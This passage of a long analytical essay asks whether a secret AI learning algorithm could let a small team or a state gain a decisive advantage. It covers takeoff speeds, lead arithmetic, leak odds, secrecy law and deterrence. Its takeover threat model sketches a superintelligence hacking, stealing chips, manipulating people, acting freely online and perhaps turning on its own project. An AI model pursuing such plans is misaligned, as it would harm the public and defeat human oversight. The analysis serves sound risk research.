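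He did describe an exception, in which one resource suddenly becomes far more important and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, particularly if they took most of the world by surprise. A secret algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would be such a surprise. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether a sudden jump will happen, and much less about what would follow.

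Christiano also thinks a major power is in a different position from a small group. In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, he agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large institutions. He imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism enhanced by new technology, plus "some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. He usually imagines that AIs have already taken over the company by then.

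The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the reading group's main historical example. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Critics responded that European diseases had killed many of the defenders and that many local rebels had joined the invaders. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans. That seems right, but success would then depend on finding a conflict to exploit, which a discoverer can't count on.

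A group that takes over an institution avoids Christiano's arithmetic, because it can use the state's resources without first matching them. Persuading or replacing enough officials would still take time. Even if the group succeeded completely, it would control only one country, which would then face the other nuclear powers.

### What the conversion requires

A superintelligent system could begin some of the work immediately, using only an internet connection to earn money, break into computers, run copies of itself on more hardware, persuade people and design new technology. Byrnes uses the term "free energy" for opportunities that nobody has yet exploited, including profitable deals, badly secured chips and people who are easy to manipulate. He expects a new superintelligence to find an extraordinary amount of it. Early gains would also make later ones easier, since an AI could use stolen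 chips to steal more.

Weaker AI systems might use up many of these opportunities first, by taking the easy profits and closing security holes. Christiano would have been surprised if the world were still completely unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Byrnes replies that a much more capable system would find plenty of opportunities that its predecessors had missed. The disagreement is hard to settle in advance, but it matters a lot because a well-defended world could stretch conversion from weeks to years.

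The system eventually has to affect the physical world. Bostrom thinks one helpful person might be enough to start. He retells a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, in which an AI orders custom-made biological molecules online and gets somebody to combine them into a primitive molecular machine, which then builds better ones. AlphaFold 2 has since made great progress in predicting how proteins fold, which is closely related to the scenario's first step, but nobody has built anything like the self-improving molecular factory it ends with. If a superintelligence could build one, turning its advantage into physical power might take weeks. Otherwise it would need ordinary factories and would depend on their owners, suppliers and delivery times.

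Faster research does little to weaken nuclear deterrence. To dominate a nuclear power by force, the discoverer would have to disable almost all of its weapons at once, including those on submarines at sea. If the target has 1,000 warheads, an attack that destroys 95% of them leaves 50. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real targets without giving itself away. Mateusz expects that a race in which neither side gains a decisive advantage could end in a stand-off like the Cold War. Bostrom mentions propaganda so effective that countries disarm voluntarily, which would make an attack unnecessary. But disarming would take time, and the plan could fail if a single nuclear power refused.

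Other countries might also form a coalition against the leader. Christiano expects coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of competing factions remain. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is harder to share than goods, because it depends more on rare individuals talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project that might gain the decisive advantage. A coalition couldn't share a secret algorithm that none of its members knew, but it could cut off the discoverer's chips and money once it recognized the danger. It would also have more people looking for the algorithm, and only one of them would have to find it. The discoverer therefore has good reason to stay hidden, but staying hidden rules out most of the building and buying that would make it powerful.

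### A thousand chips and six months

Suppose a team has a superintelligent system, 1,000 chips that are each about as fast as a gaming graphics card, and six months before a rival catches up. If Byrnes is right that one such card can run a human-level mind at human speed, the team has the equivalent of 1,000 people working around the clock. In six months they can do 4.4 million hours of work, which would take one person about 2,200 years at normal working hours. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Bostrom, and together they would have worked 5.2 million hours in a single 40-hour week. Most of them were construction workers or building operators, but a plan that involves factories would need such people too.

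If Byrnes's hundredfold reduction for more efficient software is right and the chips have enough memory, the total rises to about 220,000 years of work. But the team would need all its chips just to train the system if Cannell's higher estimate is right. The team might also be able to run fewer copies faster. Ten copies at 100 times human speed would each have the equivalent of 50 years to think.

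Byrnes pictures superintelligence as an army of a million scaled-up copies of John von Neumann, running at very high speed and linked by telepathy. This team has a thousand copies running at ordinary speed, so it would probably first look for more hardware.

If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the six months cost about $9 million. If the team could sell all the work at $100 an hour, it would earn about $440 million, 50 times what it spent on chips. At $1,000 an hour, it would earn 500 times what it spent. Even that is below the thousandfold gain that Christiano considered too small, and he was thinking of a team with about a hundred times as much money. The team could reinvest, since $440 million would rent 50,000 chips for another six months. But it would first have to sell a lot of work, and customers and data-centre owners might start to ask questions. Stealing computing power would be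 quicker, but the team would have to let the system act freely on the internet. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might be powerful enough to turn against its own project as well as the rest of the world.

In six months, the team could probably get rich and gather a lot of secret information. It would be less likely to gain control of its own government, because elections and appointments rarely fit that schedule, though a team with powerful friends might manage it. It almost certainly couldn't build a conventional army in that time, so world domination would require a shortcut, such as Yudkowsky's molecular factory or stealing an enormous number of chips unnoticed. Bostrom cautions that a superintelligence might find better plans than any humans can think of, so a small chance of world domination remains.

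Six months would be a good result for safety work by Byrnes's standards. The team could test the system carefully and prepare warnings for whoever built the next one. The team could also ask the thousand copies to do safety research, but if it didn't trust them, people would have to check their answers. A dozen researchers couldn't read 2,200 years of work in six months, so most of that labour would be useless unless the copies produced results much easier to check than to discover.

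## How takeoff speed changes the lead that is needed

How much a team can do with a six-month lead depends on how fast its AI improves in that time and whether everyone else's AI is improving too. Published estimates of the length of takeoff range from hours to more than a decade, partly because people measure it from different starting points.

### How long takeoff might last

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the shortest takeoff. In the 2008 essay *hard takeoff* he compares an AI that improves itself to an investor who spends the interest from bonds on more bonds. An investor who buys no more bonds earns the same amount every year, but one who reinvests earns in proportion to a growing total:

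**dy/dt = m × y**

Yudkowsky expects an AI's self-improvement either to stall or to become too fast for people to follow, because a pace in between would require the returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate. For example, if each improvement leads to 0.8 further improvements on average, the chain ends after about five. If each one leads to 1.2, the chain can continue until it reaches some other limit.

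One reader replied that *m* can have any value, and that no particular value separates fast from slow. If *m* is 0.7 a year, ability doubles about once a year; at 250 a year, it doubles about once a day. The equation doesn't determine which value is right, and Yudkowsky himself doubted that mathematics could predict the path.

Yudkowsky said at the time that he had in mind a takeoff of weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. These short durations depend more on how fast a machine could think. He argued that computers had advanced far beyond the theory of how to use them for thinking, so the first correct design would be fast from the start. *The Weak Inside View* imagines engineers whose minds run a million times faster than ours and who would do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

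His opponent in that debate, the economist Robin Hanson, put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 10%. But Hanson also thought the next jump in economic growth might leave the economy doubling every week to every month, after a transition of a few years at most. They disagreed mainly about whether one project could capture all of the new growth.

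Another reader of *hard takeoff* objected that the AI's working code would probably be small and already well optimized, and that most of its mind would consist of learned connections it couldn't easily redesign. This description fits today's neural networks and Byrnes's picture of the cortex. An AI with an efficient learning algorithm might therefore gain little from rewriting its core code, but it could still improve quickly by learning more, running faster or using more chips.

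Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, considers a continuous acceleration shared by many projects more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would involve rapid growth. World output takes some 23 years to double at about 3% a year, and doubling in four years would require 19% a year.

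His main argument, which he repeats in the post *arguments about fast takeoff*, is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. Somebody will therefore probably build the worse version first. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception in the history of technology.

Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is that chimpanzees, our close relatives, are useless at science. If an early AI were like a chimpanzee, it would change very little, and its successor would come as a shock. He replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for scientific ability, while developers will try to make every version of their AI useful. He also lists the idea that powerful AI depends on some "secret sauce", and asks why it should. An efficient general learning algorithm would be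 such a secret sauce. Byrnes expects half-finished versions of it to look unimpressive next to LLMs, so they wouldn't have the impact that Christiano's argument requires.

Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his probability as about a third. A comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently also his, raises it from 30% to between 40% and 50%. The comment includes a calculation of the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. It assumes that AI can do any work that people do and that AI output triples every year. When AI output equals human output, the total is twice what people produce alone. A year later AI produces three times as much as people do, so the total has doubled again. In the four years before that one-year doubling, AI output had grown from almost nothing, so the economy had already roughly doubled.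 If AI output more than triples each year, the one-year doubling comes before a four-year doubling is complete, and takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects that once AI systems do as much research as people, the amount they do would grow at least 25-fold a year, 2.5-fold from additional chips and tenfold from greater efficiency. Output could grow more slowly than research effort, since ideas still have to become products, but it would take a severe bottleneck to reduce 25-fold growth to less than threefold.

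Tom Davidson's model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy lies between these positions. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. He tracks progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that training AI to automate all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to automate 20%, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

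Davidson estimates that human investment alone would cover that distance in about eight years by a simple calculation, or 12 years once he includes more of the bottlenecks. When he lets AI do a growing share of the research, the time falls to five years. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs gives a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. He expects superintelligence less than a year after that, because fully capable AI would multiply the effort going into better algorithms more than tenfold. This last step is not so different from Yudkowsky's takeoff, which starts much later than Davidson's.

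Davidson assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up present methods. His model leaves out new kinds of algorithm, so it can describe the conditions in which a secret breakthrough would happen but not the breakthrough itself.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, covers the last part of the same path, from AI that outperforms human programmers to superintelligence, in about a year. Automated AI research provides most of the speed. On the way, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model.

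Both Davidson's estimate and *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described a "maybe noticeable" boost, which is what we should expect near the start of any gradual takeoff. We can infer little from it about whether the rest of the takeoff would take one year or ten, and almost nothing about a method that doesn't exist yet.

### Counting a lead in ideas or in time

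We need to know not only how long takeoff would last, but also what happens to a lead as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo built a toy model of this in 2019. In the model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. A project can use all public ideas and its own hoard, but not its competitors' hoards. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has access to the most ideas, even though the other projects together discover far more.

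He imagined leading companies "going quiet" near the start of takeoff and living on money from investors or governments. They would go on using public research while publishing nothing themselves. In his story, leaks, spies and sales shorten the leader's advantage from a year to six months, by which time six months is worth 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. (By his own assumption that progress would be 10 to 100 times faster, it should be 5 to 50 years. The low end is then well short of the 30 years that he considers decisive.)

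A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had mixed up the number of ideas a project is ahead by with the time its rivals need to reach its present position. The two are related roughly like this:

**clock-time lead = idea lead ÷ ideas the rival gains per year**

A leader with 100 ideas that its rival lacks is one year ahead if the rival gains 100 ideas a year. If research speeds up and the rival gains 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

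Whether the clock-time lead shrinks depends on how much of the progress is public. Suppose nobody publishes, and each project makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has, doubling its stock every year. The leader starts with 200 ideas and the rival with 100. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The leader's advantage has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the rival is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they still reach the motorway three seconds apart.

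Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Suppose also that the leader starts with the same 100-idea lead, worth one year at the old pace. Research then speeds up, and over the next year 900 new ideas become public, while the leader discovers 100 of its own and the rival 80. The lead grows to 120 ideas, but the rival now gains 980 ideas a year, so the lead is worth only about six weeks.

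Kokotajlo thinks maintaining a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. A three-year lead means being 300 ideas ahead when progress runs at 100 ideas a year, but 3,000 ideas ahead when it runs at 1,000 a year, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace.

Kokotajlo conjectures that when progress speeds up, the lead a project needs shrinks as fast as the lead it has, in which case the speed-up would do no harm. For example, if the project needs a lead of thirty years at 100 ideas a year, or three years at 1,000 ideas a year, it needs 3,000 ideas either way, and a leader with 100 has a thirtieth of that. When a commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend directly on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said there was probably a better model along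 those lines. If it does depend on ideas, a general speed-up shortens the leader's advantage in time without changing how close it is to a decisive one.

How quickly it can do that depends mostly on its share of all research. Suppose a leader makes a fraction *f* of the world's discoveries and hoards them, while everyone else publishes. If total discovery continues at a steady pace, each year of work adds this many years to its lead:

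**f / (1 − f)**

A project that makes 10% of all discoveries gains about 40 days on its rivals each year. At that rate, it would need 27 years to get three years ahead and 2.7 years to get 0.3 years ahead. A project that makes 30% gains about five months a year, which cuts those times to seven years and about eight months. Kokotajlo thinks a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. By this calculation, he could be right at the fast end of his range, where a lead of 0.3 years is enough, but he is unlikely to be right at the slow end.

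### When the lead is a single idea

In Kokotajlo's model, any idea can make up for any other. An efficient general learning algorithm would be different, because a rival who lacks the central idea can't replace it with a thousand improvements to language models. Dividing the discoverer's lead in ideas by the number the rival gains each year would therefore not give the time the rival needs to catch up. The rival has to get the central idea and then build the system, so public progress would not automatically erode the lead.

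Progress in ordinary AI could indirectly erode the advantage of a secret method. Better research tools and brain maps would make rediscovery more likely, and better AI assistants would help rivals catch up faster. Ordinary AI might also become so capable that the secret method adds little to it. Christiano thinks even the worse version of powerful AI would almost certainly have given a decisive advantage if somebody had introduced it in 2018. The same algorithm would be worth much less in a world where many companies already had such systems. A discoverer who expects ordinary AI to take off soon therefore has little time to use the secret method, even if nobody else learns it.

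A lead that rests on a single idea is also riskier than one that rests on a hundred small ones. Suppose each secret idea has a 10% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. A project with 100 of them will lose about ten and will almost never lose more than 20. A project whose whole lead is one idea has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same, but only the first project's loss is predictable enough to plan for.

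Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks would become less of a problem in a faster takeoff, because research might speed up 10 or 100 times without making people gossip, change jobs or spy much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a useful analogy for this, though it uses it to discuss bad decisions rather than secrecy. If technology moves ten times as fast and people don't, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have fewer lunches and conferences between one discovery and the next, and so fewer chances to leak.

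At the invented leak rate of 0.3 a year from the earlier example, a secret has a 41% chance of lasting through a three-year takeoff without a leak, and a 91% chance of lasting through a 0.3-year one. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review made much the same point. Kokotajlo agreed that it made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the shrinking of clock-time leads. That shrinking mostly doesn't occur for a single compact idea, so the argument about leaks is stronger here than in the case he was discussing. But the argument only covers human channels. If AI systems search for the same idea or break into the discoverer's computers, those risks speed up along with the takeoff.

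The effect of a leak depends on who gets the idea. A spy agency or a competitor would probably keep it quiet, so two projects would be developing the new method and neither would publish. If the secret lasted six months before leaking and the two projects are equally good, the rival will stay six months behind throughout.

A six-month lead matters more the faster the leader and its rival both improve. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, but if ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. A lead that would hardly matter in Christiano's slow takeoff could therefore be overwhelming in Yudkowsky's fast one.

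If the leak reaches the public instead, thousands of researchers start publishing improvements that everybody can use, the effect Kokotajlo compares to a wind. The discoverer can use these improvements too, but its own secrets soon make up only a tiny part of what is known. A six-month lead might then shrink to weeks.

### Why fast building also helps the rival

A method that takes little time to develop may seem ideal for keeping a lead, but it is also easy for the next person who learns of it. Rearranging the condition for a sufficient lead gives the minimum length of the secret:

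**secrecy needed = conversion time + (building time − catch-up time)**

If a rival builds as fast as the discoverer did, the expression in brackets is zero, so the result is the same whether building takes a week or ten years.

Suppose a discoverer needs 12 months to build the system and six more to turn it into power that nobody can undo, finishing in month 18. A rival who works at the same speed but gets the idea in month 6 also finishes building in month 18, which is just too late, so six months of secrecy are enough.

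A better-equipped rival might need only four months to turn the idea into a working system, so the secret has to last 14 months to keep that rival from having one before month 18. If the rival gets the idea in month 6, its system is working by month 10, two months before the discoverer's.

A larger lab could plausibly repeat the discoverer's year of work in four months if much of it can be shared out. Suppose the discoverer spent ten months on research and two on training runs that can't be sped up. A lab with five times as many researchers might do the research in two months and the training in another two. Real projects don't divide so neatly, because people have to wait for each other's results. But the lab knows that the method works, which the discoverer didn't, and it may have AI systems that can do some of the research.

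A better-equipped rival can save at most the time the discoverer took to build the system. A rival who could build it overnight would add two months to the time the discovery must stay secret if the discoverer took two months, and five years if the discoverer took five years. A sharp takeoff is therefore better for small discoverers, because a slow one gives a richer competitor much more time to use its resources.

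A sharp takeoff wouldn't help the discoverer much if turning superintelligence into domination were slow. Suppose anyone who knows the secret can build a superintelligence in one month, but the discoverer's plan then requires factories and takes another two years. The secret has to last two years. If it gets out after four months, the rival has its own superintelligence in month 5, when the discoverer still has 20 months of construction left. Yudkowsky mostly avoids this problem by expecting superintelligence to develop molecular machines very quickly. For anyone who doubts that, quick self-improvement is weaker evidence of quick domination.

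The discoverer can build faster by hiring, but everyone it hires could leak the idea. A larger team doesn't necessarily make a leak more likely, though, because it finishes sooner. Byrnes's upper estimate is 30 person-years of work, which would take five people six years, or 30 people one year if the work divided perfectly. At the invented rate of one leak per hundred person-years, both teams have a 74% chance of finishing without a leak.

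The two teams differ in how long they are exposed to risks other than leaks. If the yearly rate of independent rediscovery is 0.2, the team of 30 has an 82% chance of finishing before anyone else finds the method, compared with 30% for the team of five. The chance of escaping both leaks and rediscovery is 61% for the large team and 22% for the small one. The large team has a higher risk of leaks afterwards, since 30 people still know the secret during the conversion. It would also do worse if new staff spent months learning the field before they could contribute, which seems likely for a method that few people understand.

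### How long the secret would have to last

The next table compares three secrecy durations with the views on takeoff. Four months and a year are within the range for recent machine learning secrets. Three years is slightly shorter than the time GCHQ kept Cocks's version of RSA to itself.

The table treats each author's takeoff time as the discoverer's building time. Two months is a generous figure for Yudkowsky's view, and one year is both the middle of Byrnes's range and about the length of takeoff in *AI 2027*. Davidson's four years are his median of three plus up to one more to reach superintelligence. Christiano's five years are a four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling. In every row, conversion takes half as long as building, as in the example with 12 months of building and six of conversion. An equal rival takes as long to build as the discoverer, and a faster rival takes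 a third as long.

| Takeoff view | Building time | Secrecy needed against an equal rival | Secrecy needed against a faster rival | Are 4 months enough? | Is 1 year enough? | Are 3 years enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2 months | 1 month | About 2 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Byrnes, *AI 2027* | 12 months | 6 months | 14 months | No | Equal rival only | Yes |
| Davidson | 4 years | 2 years | 4 years 8 months | No | No | Equal rival only |
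| Christiano | 5 years | 2 years 6 months | 5 years 10 months | No | No | Equal rival only |

These results depend heavily on the assumption that links conversion time to building time. If conversion took six months in every row, an equal rival would have to be without the idea for six months under every view, so a one-year secret would be enough. Against a faster rival, the last two rows would still require more than three years. The link is plausible for work that a superintelligence can do on computers, since a system that improves quickly probably does other research quickly too. It is much less plausible for persuading a parliament or building a factory.

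The last two rows are also the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. Christiano expects useful weaker versions to appear first and change the economy. A team couldn't double world output with its method and keep the method's existence secret, and by then competitors would have had years to search. Davidson describes the growth of a whole industry, which no single project could hide. These rows therefore show only what would happen if a secret method took as long to mature as Christiano and Davidson expect ordinary AI to take. *AI 2027* also concerns ordinary AI, but the year it describes is short enough for a secret to survive.

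A discoverer won't know in advance how long its secret will last. If the median is one year and the risk of exposure is constant, the secret has a 71% chance of surviving for six months and a 45% chance of surviving for 14 months. The chance is 25% for the two years in Davidson's row, and about 4% for the longer lead needed there against the faster rival. In Yudkowsky's row, the chance is 87% even against the faster rival. If the median is four months, the chances for six and 14 months fall to 35% and 9%.

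If Byrnes is right about the pace and the breakthrough stays secret as long as OpenAI's reasoning method did, whether the discoverer's lead is long enough depends almost entirely on who gets the idea next. An equally small group that rediscovered the method after ten months would be too late to stop the discoverer from converting its lead into a safe advantage. A large lab that hired one of the developers in the same month would finish its own system in month 14, two months after the discoverer had a working system and four months before the discoverer's advantage was safe.

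## If a state makes the discovery

A government could improve every term in the inequality because it can punish people who talk, doesn't need customers, and already owns large computers and employs spies. But it may not be the one to find the algorithm.

In 1970 hardly anyone outside agencies such as GCHQ worked on codes, so the state employed the people most likely to discover public-key encryption. Today most machine learning researchers work for companies and universities. The closest thing to a state search for the brain's learning method may be MICrONS. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, launched the programme in 2016 to reverse-engineer the cortex's algorithms for use in machine learning. It paid universities and the Allen Institute to do the work, and they put their map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex online. If the missing fact were in such a map,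 rivals could find it too. A state therefore seems more likely to take over the algorithm from someone else than to discover it.

### What a state could do with it

A state could start using the method without buying anything or constructing a building that satellites could detect. El Capitan, the supercomputer the United States built for its nuclear weapons programme, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, each much faster than a gaming card. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card can run a human-level mind, El Capitan could do at least 44 times as much work as the thousand-chip team in the earlier example, or about 97,000 years of work in six months.

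An intelligence agency could also put a superintelligent hacker or codebreaker to work within weeks, because it already has targets, intercepted messages and staff who know what to look for. Other uses of the discovery, such as building new weapons or overcoming nuclear deterrence, would speed up less. A state can also waste its lead, as GCHQ did for nearly eight years.

The strictest of RAND's security levels would slow the research. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that isolation and intense surveillance might put off the best researchers, and that a project concentrated in one place is easier to destroy in a single attack.

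The earlier example of a discoverer who builds in 12 months and faces a better-equipped rival shows how much delay a state could accept for tighter secrecy. If the state runs the project like an ordinary lab, it needs 14 months of secrecy. With invented yearly rates of 0.3 for leaks and 0.2 for rediscovery, the secret has a 56% chance of lasting that long. Strict isolation might cut the leak rate to 0.1. If isolation also doubled the building time, the secret would have to last 26 months, and the chance would fall to 52%. If it lengthened building by only a quarter, the chance would rise to 65%. At these rates, isolation helps as long as it adds less than about nine months.

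### Whether the law reaches a private discovery

Executive Order 13526, issued in December 2009, lets American officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced or commissioned it. An algorithm a company developed with its own money doesn't meet that condition. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* notes that the order also tells officials not to classify information when they significantly doubt the need, but few would doubt it for this discovery.

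The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions, but only through patent applications. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, still applied in July 2026 to inventions in which the government has no property interest. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency objects, the office withholds the patent and orders secrecy. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), the inventor then can't reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order. Agencies can renew an order each year, and during a national emergency it continues automatically until six months after the emergency ends.

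The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* cites Patent Office figures showing that 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies imposed 356 of them that year, compared with 45 in 2020. None of the 356 was a "John Doe" order, which agencies impose on private inventors, though they had imposed 25 of those the year before. The Federation calls John Doe orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private person's speech in advance.

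The Invention Secrecy Act affects only discoverers who want a patent. Someone who wants secrecy has little reason to apply for one, and a paper can be published without an application. In 1978 the government used the Act to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a cipher device. He and the university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months. Every rival would learn from a similar dispute over a learning algorithm that something important existed.

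The Atomic Energy Act sets a much broader rule for nuclear data. Information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their materials is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Under this "born secret" doctrine, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would be creating secret data before any official had seen it. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists the Act with patent secrecy and export controls as the federal controls on privately generated science. But Restricted Data is limited to nuclear matters, so the rule doesn't cover a learning algorithm.

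Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but passing it after the discovery would draw attention to the discovery. To pass it beforehand, lawmakers would have to define a method that nobody had seen, and a broad definition might cover thousands of ordinary machine learning papers. Courts have also rarely tested the nuclear rule. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to explain how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Another publication could print a compact algorithm just as easily.

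Export controls can stop a company from sending controlled technology abroad or explaining it to a foreign employee within the country. They generally don't apply to published research.

British law has similar gaps. The patent office can suppress an application that might endanger national security, and the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to pass valuable trade secrets to a foreign power. The broadest power over a private finding probably comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block the sale or licensing of ideas and techniques. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a company in Beijing. But this power applies only when someone acquires something, so it wouldn't stop a researcher from publishing a paper.

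The Chinese government has the widest powers of the three. Its state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological secrets even if the state doesn't own them. Inventors need a security review before applying abroad to patent something they invented in China. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that leading Chinese AI firms must assist the government whenever it asks. A Chinese lab could therefore hardly refuse to hand over an algorithm, but it might publish the method before officials understood its importance.

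### Taking over somebody else's finding

A government can most easily take over a discovery with the discoverer's consent. It could hire a small team, or pay a company to continue the work under a classified contract. Either would give the government the ownership or control that American classification rules require.

An unwilling company would be harder to deal with. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) suggest that nationalizing an American AI company might require a new law or the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. They advise governments to prepare these options early.

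A Reagan administration policy gives universities some protection against restrictions on their research. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers federally funded research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. It says those results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that agencies should use classification if national security requires control. Agencies are supposed to consider classification before they award the grant, when nobody yet knows what the research will find.

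By the time a state takes over a discovery, the secret may already have escaped. Suppose 40 people at a lab know the method, and the government steps in after six months. At the invented rates of one leak per hundred person-years and 0.2 rediscoveries a year, there is a 26% chance that a rival already has the idea, and officials might never find out. Some of the 40 may also refuse to work for the military or fail to get a security clearance, and they would still know the method.

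Rivals may notice the takeover itself. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. If a well-known AI team suddenly stopped publishing and moved to a government site, foreign agencies would probably draw a similar conclusion.

### What suspicious rivals might do

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could dominate them, and that each government, foreseeing this, has reason not to attempt dominance. They call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Barnett and Scher describe an escalation that could begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's models and end with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. They think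 stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it.

A state might not be able to detect a rival's project if it uses an efficient algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites can easily spot a large AI compound and that computing hardware is easier to track than an algorithm. For projects that need little computing power, they rely on future AI-assisted inspections. An AI Frontiers article argues that such tools may arrive too late. It says a state watching chips and data centres could miss new algorithms, architectures and data-efficient learning. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

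A rival that suspects a breakthrough has several options, some of which require very little information.

| Reaction | What the rival must know | Likely effect on the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Start a crash programme | That a breakthrough may exist | Faster rediscovery and shorter catch-up time |
| Spy on the project or recruit its staff | Who is involved | Shorter secrecy duration |
| Sabotage the software | Which computers matter | Longer building time |
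| Attack with missiles | Where the work happens | Longer building time, with a risk of war |

Sabotage would also delay the project less than it would delay an ordinary AI project. Replacing a destroyed data centre can take a year or more, while a team that loses ten chips can buy ten more. An attacker would do better to target software or people. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian site whose control computers had no internet connection, and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Killing two members of a five-person team could set the project back badly, but the other three would still know the idea.

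*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, already doubts that states could agree on limits that can be monitored, or stop ordinary AI progress by sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. If a secret team had only a few chips, a government might not know where to aim its missiles.

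Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea that capable states would threaten any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. That seems plausible, but states could easily be wrong about which projects are dangerous. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival state has the algorithm at 2%. A dozen of the rival's neuroscientists then stop publishing, which would happen in 80% of cases if the project were real and in 10% if it weren't. The chance rises to only 14%. A government that attacked on this evidence would be targeting a nonexistent project about six times out of seven.

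Most governments would therefore probably begin by spying on the discoverer and starting their own research programme. Both are cheap and can be done without starting a war, and either could uncover the secret.

### Does racing still defeat itself?

The case for a national race to superintelligence assumes that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept both and argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating, because rivals will keep pace if they can steal the leader's work and will have reason to attack before the leader finishes if they can't.

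Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rivals may not realize what superintelligence would mean, they may think they can win the race themselves, or the leader may hide its progress. They consider the third unlikely because other states can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activities. If the breakthrough is an efficient algorithm, the researchers' activities might be the only detectable sign of the project, which makes this exception much more plausible.

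Katzke and Futerman also use a simple game to argue that two rational states can agree to hold back. Each state gets 10 points if both show restraint and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

**10p > 2p + (1 − p)**

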